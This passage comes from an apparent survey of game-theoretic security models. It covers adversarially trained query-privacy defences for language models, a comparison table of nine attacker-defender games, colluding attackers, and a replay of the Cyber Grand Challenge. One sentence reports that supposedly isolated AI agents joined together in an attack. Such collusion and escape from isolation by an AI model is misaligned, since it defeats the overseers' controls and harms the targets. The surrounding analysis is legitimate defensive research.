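where *α* and *β* set the importance of usefulness and privacy. Without the first term, the defender could win by asking about something irrelevant.

The two models train in turn. In each round, the defender writes several sets of vaguer questions for each original question. The attacker trains on these sets, with the originals as the correct answers, and then tries to reconstruct the original from each one. Training then makes the defender more likely to write the set with the highest reward and less likely to write the one with the lowest.

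On biomedical questions, the attacker's top-ranked guess succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time against Yao and colleagues' system and 19.3 per cent against the most private of four earlier methods. With a different pair of local and cloud models, the figures were 11.1 and 12.0 per cent. The gain in usefulness was clearer. The system scored 21.4 on word overlap with a reference answer, while the best earlier method scored 19.4. The local model alone scored 16.1, and the cloud model scored 25.0 when it saw the real question.

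These leakage rates apply only to the attackers tested. The trained attacker approximates the worst case, as projected gradient descent does for images. A cloud provider with a stronger model or a record of the user's earlier questions might reconstruct more. There is also no proof that the two models, trained in turn, will settle on a robust defence. Researchers reported in October 2025 that published defences for language models failed once attackers adapted to them. A fairer test would be to freeze Yao and colleagues' defender after training and then train new, stronger attackers against it.

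## What the nine models share and where they differ

All nine models set one attacker against one defender. They differ in what each side knows and can do, how long play lasts, where the payoffs come from, and how researchers tested the results.

| Model | Players | Knowledge | Actions | Duration | Source of payoffs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm with a sensor (Alpcan and Başar) | Attacker, defender, random sensor | Both know the payoffs and error rates; the defender sees alerts | Attack or wait; respond or not | One round | Chosen by the researchers | Worked examples |
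| Ad hoc network (Liu and colleagues) | Node; neighbour, malicious or regular | The node knows only the odds that its neighbour is malicious | Attack or wait; monitor or not | One round or many | Chosen values for data and energy | Worked examples |
| FlipIt (van Dijk and colleagues) | Attacker, defender | Both know the costs; neither sees the other's moves | Take control | Endless, in continuous time | Illustrative costs | Simulation; people playing a computer |
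| Stopping game (Hammar and Stadler) | Attacker, defender | The defender sees alert counts; the attacker sees everything | Start and stop; seven responses in a fixed order | Steps of 30 seconds | Chosen by the researchers | Emulated network |
| Gaussian jamming (Başar) | Transmitter with receiver; jammer | Both know the power limits and noise; the jammer hears the signal | Any signal within a power limit; any estimate | One reading at a time | Mean squared error | Proof |
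| LTE jamming (Aziz and colleagues) | Base station; jammer, cheater or saboteur | The base station knows only the odds of each type; both see past actions | Five each | Endless rounds | Simulated phone cell | Simulation |
| Spam filtering (Brückner and Scheffer) | Filter; one sender standing for all | The filter knows the price of changes; the sender sees the filter | Weights; changes to a message | Filter first, then sender | Prediction loss and assumed prices | Recorded e-mail |
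| Label flipping (Zhang and Zhu) | Networked learner; attacker at some nodes | The attacker knows the data, algorithm and network | Weights; a limited number of flips | Rounds of training | Training loss | Standard datasets, simulated attacker |
| Adversarial examples (Mądry and colleagues) | Classifier; attacker | The attacker sees the weights; the defender knows the limit on changes | Weights; any change within the limit | Classifier first, then attacker | Prediction loss | Standard images, automated attacks |

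### Information, actions and duration

The stopping game comes closest to the information that a real defender has, because it uses alert counts measured on running software. But its defender knows what the attacker wants, whereas the defenders in the ad hoc network and LTE games are uncertain. The LTE game, however, unrealistically assumes that the base station correctly identifies the jammer's action after every round.

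Collins and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models of advanced persistent threats. Bayesian games let a defender learn about an attacker's aims, but only by observing its past actions, which a stealthy attacker hides. The researchers wanted a model to have realistic evidence, dependencies between machines, distinct stages of attack, and uncertainty about who the attackers are and what they can do. Different models had the first three features and part of the fourth, but no model had them all.

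Başar's jamming game has the widest action sets, so its result covers even jamming methods not yet invented, provided they use the same channel and stay within the power limit. To solve the game exactly, Başar had to assume Gaussian readings and noise and use squared error. Attackers of image classifiers also have a huge range of moves, but the defender of a neural network can only search for the worst one.

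FlipIt has the most flexible timing but only one kind of move, which always succeeds. Most of the other models use rounds. Collins and colleagues object that rounds can misrepresent a contest between an automated attack and a manual defence, because the two sides act at different speeds. They found no discussion in the literature of whether rounds or continuous time is more realistic for security problems.

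The payoffs have a firmer basis in jamming and machine learning than in intrusion detection. An engineer can measure a receiver's error or a classifier's loss, but an intrusion model needs values for a breach, a false alarm and the attacker's effort. In the alarm game, for instance, a false alarm is a fifth as bad as a breach, and Collins and colleagues find little justification for that figure. They recommend building models on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which uses experts' judgements to score how severe a software flaw is and how easy it is to exploit. They also suggest using data on exploit prices to estimate an attacker's costs. Neither source measures how much a particular intruder wants the defender's data.

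### Eighty papers on network security

Collins and colleagues chose their papers by searching Google Scholar for six phrases, such as "intrusion detection system game" and "stealthy game". For each phrase, they looked at the first 20 results of two searches. One covered papers from 2017 to 2022 in journals and conferences above a citation threshold. The other had no date limit, and they kept only the five most cited papers that met their criteria. The searches produced 147 papers, and 80 remained after they removed duplicates and papers outside their scope.

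Of the models in these papers, 76 per cent have only two players, and 79 per cent use the Nash equilibrium or a variant of it, such as the Stackelberg equilibrium. Five types of game account for 74 per cent of the models. Collins and colleagues attribute this uniformity to researchers often taking an existing game and describing its parts in security terms. This makes the mathematics easier but leaves out features of the security problem that the game wasn't designed to represent.

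None of the papers states everything that its players must know. The full list has 12 items, including the possible players, their actions and payoffs, the order of moves and the history of play. Anyone who wants to use a model has to find a value for each item, and working out which items an equilibrium depends on can take a lot of expertise in game theory.

The survey classifies three of the nine models in the table: Alpcan and Başar's game, Liu and colleagues' game, and FlipIt. In all three, the defender knows how many players there are and what each can do. In all but Liu and colleagues' game, it also knows the attacker's payoffs. Only Alpcan and Başar's game gives it any view of the attacker's current move, through the unreliable sensor.

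These percentages describe papers that were prominent in one set of searches. The survey covers four areas of network security: intrusion detection, advanced persistent threats, the sharing of threat information between firms, and moving target defence, in which a defender keeps changing a system's configuration to confuse attackers. It doesn't cover jamming or adversarial machine learning as applications, and its search for recent papers ended in 2022, before Hammar and Stadler's extended stopping game. The preference for two players also appears outside network security. Başar's model treats the transmitter and receiver as one player, and Zhang and Zhu's treats the learning nodes as one player.

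### Prediction and prescription

The survey's main argument is about what an equilibrium is for. Suppose commuters can take either of two roads. Each morning some switch to the road that was faster the day before, until the two take equally long. An equilibrium predicts this outcome, and drivers can reach it just by noticing how long their journeys took, without calculating it or knowing what the others want.

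A defender usually wants a prescription instead, because it can't let intruders break in repeatedly while both sides adjust. For that it needs the attacker's payoffs, as in the alarm game, and a list of the attacker's possible actions. Collins and colleagues know of little use of game theory in cybersecurity practice and consider the defender's lack of this information a major obstacle.

Game theory has had some use in physical security. Pawlick and colleagues cite systems for Los Angeles airport and for patrol routes in the port of Boston. A patrol planner, too, has to estimate what attackers want, but at least has a map of the places they could attack.

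The argument about payoffs is too strong for a defender who only wants to limit its losses. In Alpcan and Başar's game with the first sensor, the defender responds to six alerts in seven and loses 3 per round on average. The figure of six in seven comes from the attacker's payoffs. Now suppose the defender knows nothing about those payoffs and responds to a share *r* of alerts. Its average loss is

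15 − 40*r*/3 if the attacker always attacks,

10*r*/3 if the attacker never does.

These are equal at *r* = 0.9, where the loss is 3 whatever the attacker does. A defender who knows only its own payoffs and its sensor's error rates can therefore guarantee the result it would get on average in equilibrium.

In the alarm game, a defender can guarantee a loss of 1, again the same as in equilibrium, by raising the alarm every time. If it instead commits first to an alarm rate of 5/6, its loss falls to 5/6 if a successful attack is worth 5 to the attacker, but rises to 5/3 if the attack is worth 9. If those are the only two possible values, the defender should commit to the 5/6 rate only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the value is 5.

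Zero-sum models don't require the defender to know why anyone would attack. But Başar's model assumes a limit on the jammer's power, and Mądry and colleagues' model assumes a limit on changes to an image. Both limits describe the attacker's capabilities, which Collins and colleagues say defenders often don't know. Their objection to assuming a known action set therefore applies to zero-sum games as much as to any others.

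Some guarantees are also worthless. In FlipIt, a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's costs has to allow for one who breaks in again immediately after every reset, so the best payoff it can guarantee is zero, which it gets by never moving. Resetting a password makes sense only because stealing the new one costs the attacker something, so in this game the defender does need to estimate the attacker's costs.

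A defender who learns during play is closer to the commuters. The players in Nguyen and colleagues' game, for instance, don't need to know each other's payoffs, but they do need to see each other's moves, at least through a sensor whose errors they understand. The defender also suffers losses while it learns. Learning therefore suits a spam filter, which handles many messages and can tolerate a few mistakes, much better than it suits a firm that might not survive its first missed intrusion.

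### Warnings from the early 2000s

An attacker can also exploit the way a defender learns. Suppose the defender in the alarm game turns the alarm on only when at least a fifth of past rounds have contained an attack. An attacker who waits 40 rounds can then attack ten times in a row while the alarm is off. The defender loses as much over the 50 rounds as if it had left the alarm on throughout, but the attacker gains 50 instead of nothing.

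In the early 2000s, Hamilton, Miller and colleagues called programs with this weakness "leadable" in *Challenges in Applying Game Theory to the Domain of Information Warfare*. They suggested that a program should learn only from its mistakes. A defender who did this in the alarm game would ignore the 40 quiet rounds and turn the alarm on after the first attack instead of the tenth.

Hamilton and colleagues asked how researchers could adapt the methods behind successful chess and backgammon programs to attacks on computer networks. They listed seven difficulties, and later models dealt with some of them. Unlike chess players, attackers and defenders can move at the same time, as they do in most of the intrusion games. An attempted intrusion may fail, unlike a chess move, and stochastic games represent this by giving each move a probability of success. A network attacker can also wait a month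 between moves, which FlipIt allows.

The shortage of recorded games to learn from is only partly solved. Hammar and Stadler recorded plenty of alerts on their emulated network, but the attacks were scripted. The recordings are therefore useful for learning how an attack appears in sensor data, but much less useful for learning what an attacker will choose to do.

Hamilton and colleagues also rejected the zero-sum assumption. An attacker may want something the defender hardly cares about, and may misjudge its own progress because it doesn't know the network. This is a good objection to using a zero-sum game to predict an attack, but a weaker one to using it to guarantee a limit on the defender's loss, since an attacker with other aims can't push that loss above the worst case. The defender may, however, devote considerable resources to preventing an attack that nobody wants to make. Bayesian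 games address differing aims more directly, but only for the types of attacker that the modeller lists.

Two of the difficulties remain largely unsolved. Attackers can change their goals during a contest, whereas the jammer in the LTE game and the neighbour in the ad hoc network keep the same type throughout. Attackers can also discover new moves. Hamilton and colleagues suggested that a program could at least recognise situations where an unknown move is more likely, such as when an intruder has physical access to a machine. About two decades later, Collins and colleagues proposed giving the defender several possible sets of attacker actions and letting it learn which one the attacker has. That would help against an attacker who may or may not have a known exploit, but not against an exploit missing from every set.

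### Attackers who combine

A defender may not know how many attackers it faces, because one attacker can use many internet addresses and several attackers can work together. A Nash equilibrium doesn't account for such cooperation. Suppose a server can withstand a flood of traffic from one attacker but not from two. Attacking lowers an attacker's payoff by 1, and if the server fails, each gains 5. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to attack, because an attacker who starts alone loses 1. But if they agree to attack together, each gets 4.

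Collins and colleagues point to stricter kinds of equilibrium, such as the *k*-resilient equilibrium, in which no group of up to *k* players can gain by changing strategies together. The peaceful outcome in this example fails that test for *k* = 2. They caution that under these definitions, any players can form a group, which may not fit attackers with different motives. A criminal gang and a government's hackers might not collude in the same way, or at all.

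A two-player model can sometimes treat a group as one attacker, but the modeller has to work out what the group can do together. Suppose Başar's weather station has a transmitter power of 10 and faces two listening jammers, each with a power of 2.5. Each jammer can send −0.5*x*, so together they send −*x*, which cancels the signal and raises the error to 1. A single listening jammer with their combined power of 5 could raise it only to 0.6, so adding up the two power limits would give the receiver a false guarantee.

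Such groups can be large. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that hundreds of supposedly isolated AI agents had joined in one attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Replaying the Cyber Grand Challenge

Tests against a real opponent are rare in this field, but researchers can sometimes replay a recorded contest. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems found flaws in software, attacked one another and repaired their own programs over 95 rounds. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) used the records to test whether a game model would have improved the score of Shellphish, which came third.

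In one model, two players search for the same flaw. A player who finds it can attack, release a patch, or keep the flaw secret for later. Attacking is risky because the victim may capture the exploit and use it against the attacker. Releasing a patch is also risky because the opponent can study it to find the flaw and attack machines that haven't been patched yet.

Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw, but each knows how skilled the other is and can calculate the probability that it has. Suppose a player is sure that its opponent doesn't have the flaw, and the opponent has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in each round. After a round in which neither player attacks, the probability that the opponent has it is 0.1. If the player attacks and the opponent detects half of all attacks, the probability rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Including these probabilities in the state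 of the game turns it into a stochastic game that a computer can solve in seconds by working backwards from the last round.

An earlier model, in which each player made only one choice, concluded that at least one player should attack, but Bao and colleagues found a case in which neither should. In that case, one player's attacks are worth 2 per round and the other's 20, and the stronger player detects 90 per cent of attacks. If the weaker player attacked, the stronger one would probably detect the attack and could reuse it to do much more damage. The weaker player does better to release a patch and repair its own machines before the opponent can turn the patch into an exploit. In other examples, the best plan was to release a patch first and attack a few rounds later. Players also became more aggressive when the game was shorter.

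Shellphish had used a simple rule in the contest, attacking and patching as soon as it could. In the first test, Bao and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from the first 80 rounds and applied the resulting strategy to the rest, which involved 11 programs. The strategy improved the score on five programs and left the other six unchanged. The total rose from 38,599 to 40,733, higher than any other team's. In the second test, they estimated the parameters from only the first 15 rounds. Shellphish's score for the whole contest rose from 254,452 to 268,543, which would have put it second, about 1,500 points behind the winner. Second place paid $250,000 more than third.

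The gain was about 5.5 per cent in both tests, but the rivals in the replay repeated the moves they had made against the real Shellphish, even when the new strategy withdrew a patch and exposed a program again. The model also treated all the rival teams as one player. Because the contest wasn't zero-sum, Bao and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for the current round only, so the tests didn't use the multi-round planning that distinguishes their model from earlier ones.

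It is also unclear how much of the gain came from game theory. In the contest, a patch could lower a team's score by making its program less available. Under the new strategy, a team measured this loss after the first round of patching and withdrew patches that lost more points than they were likely to save. A team could make the same comparison using ordinary decision theory and an estimate of how often rivals would attack. Bao and colleagues compared their strategy only with what Shellphish had done. Running a simple rule based on expected losses and savings through the same replay would show how much the equilibrium added, but only a new contest could show whether the strategy would still work once the other teams adapted to it.
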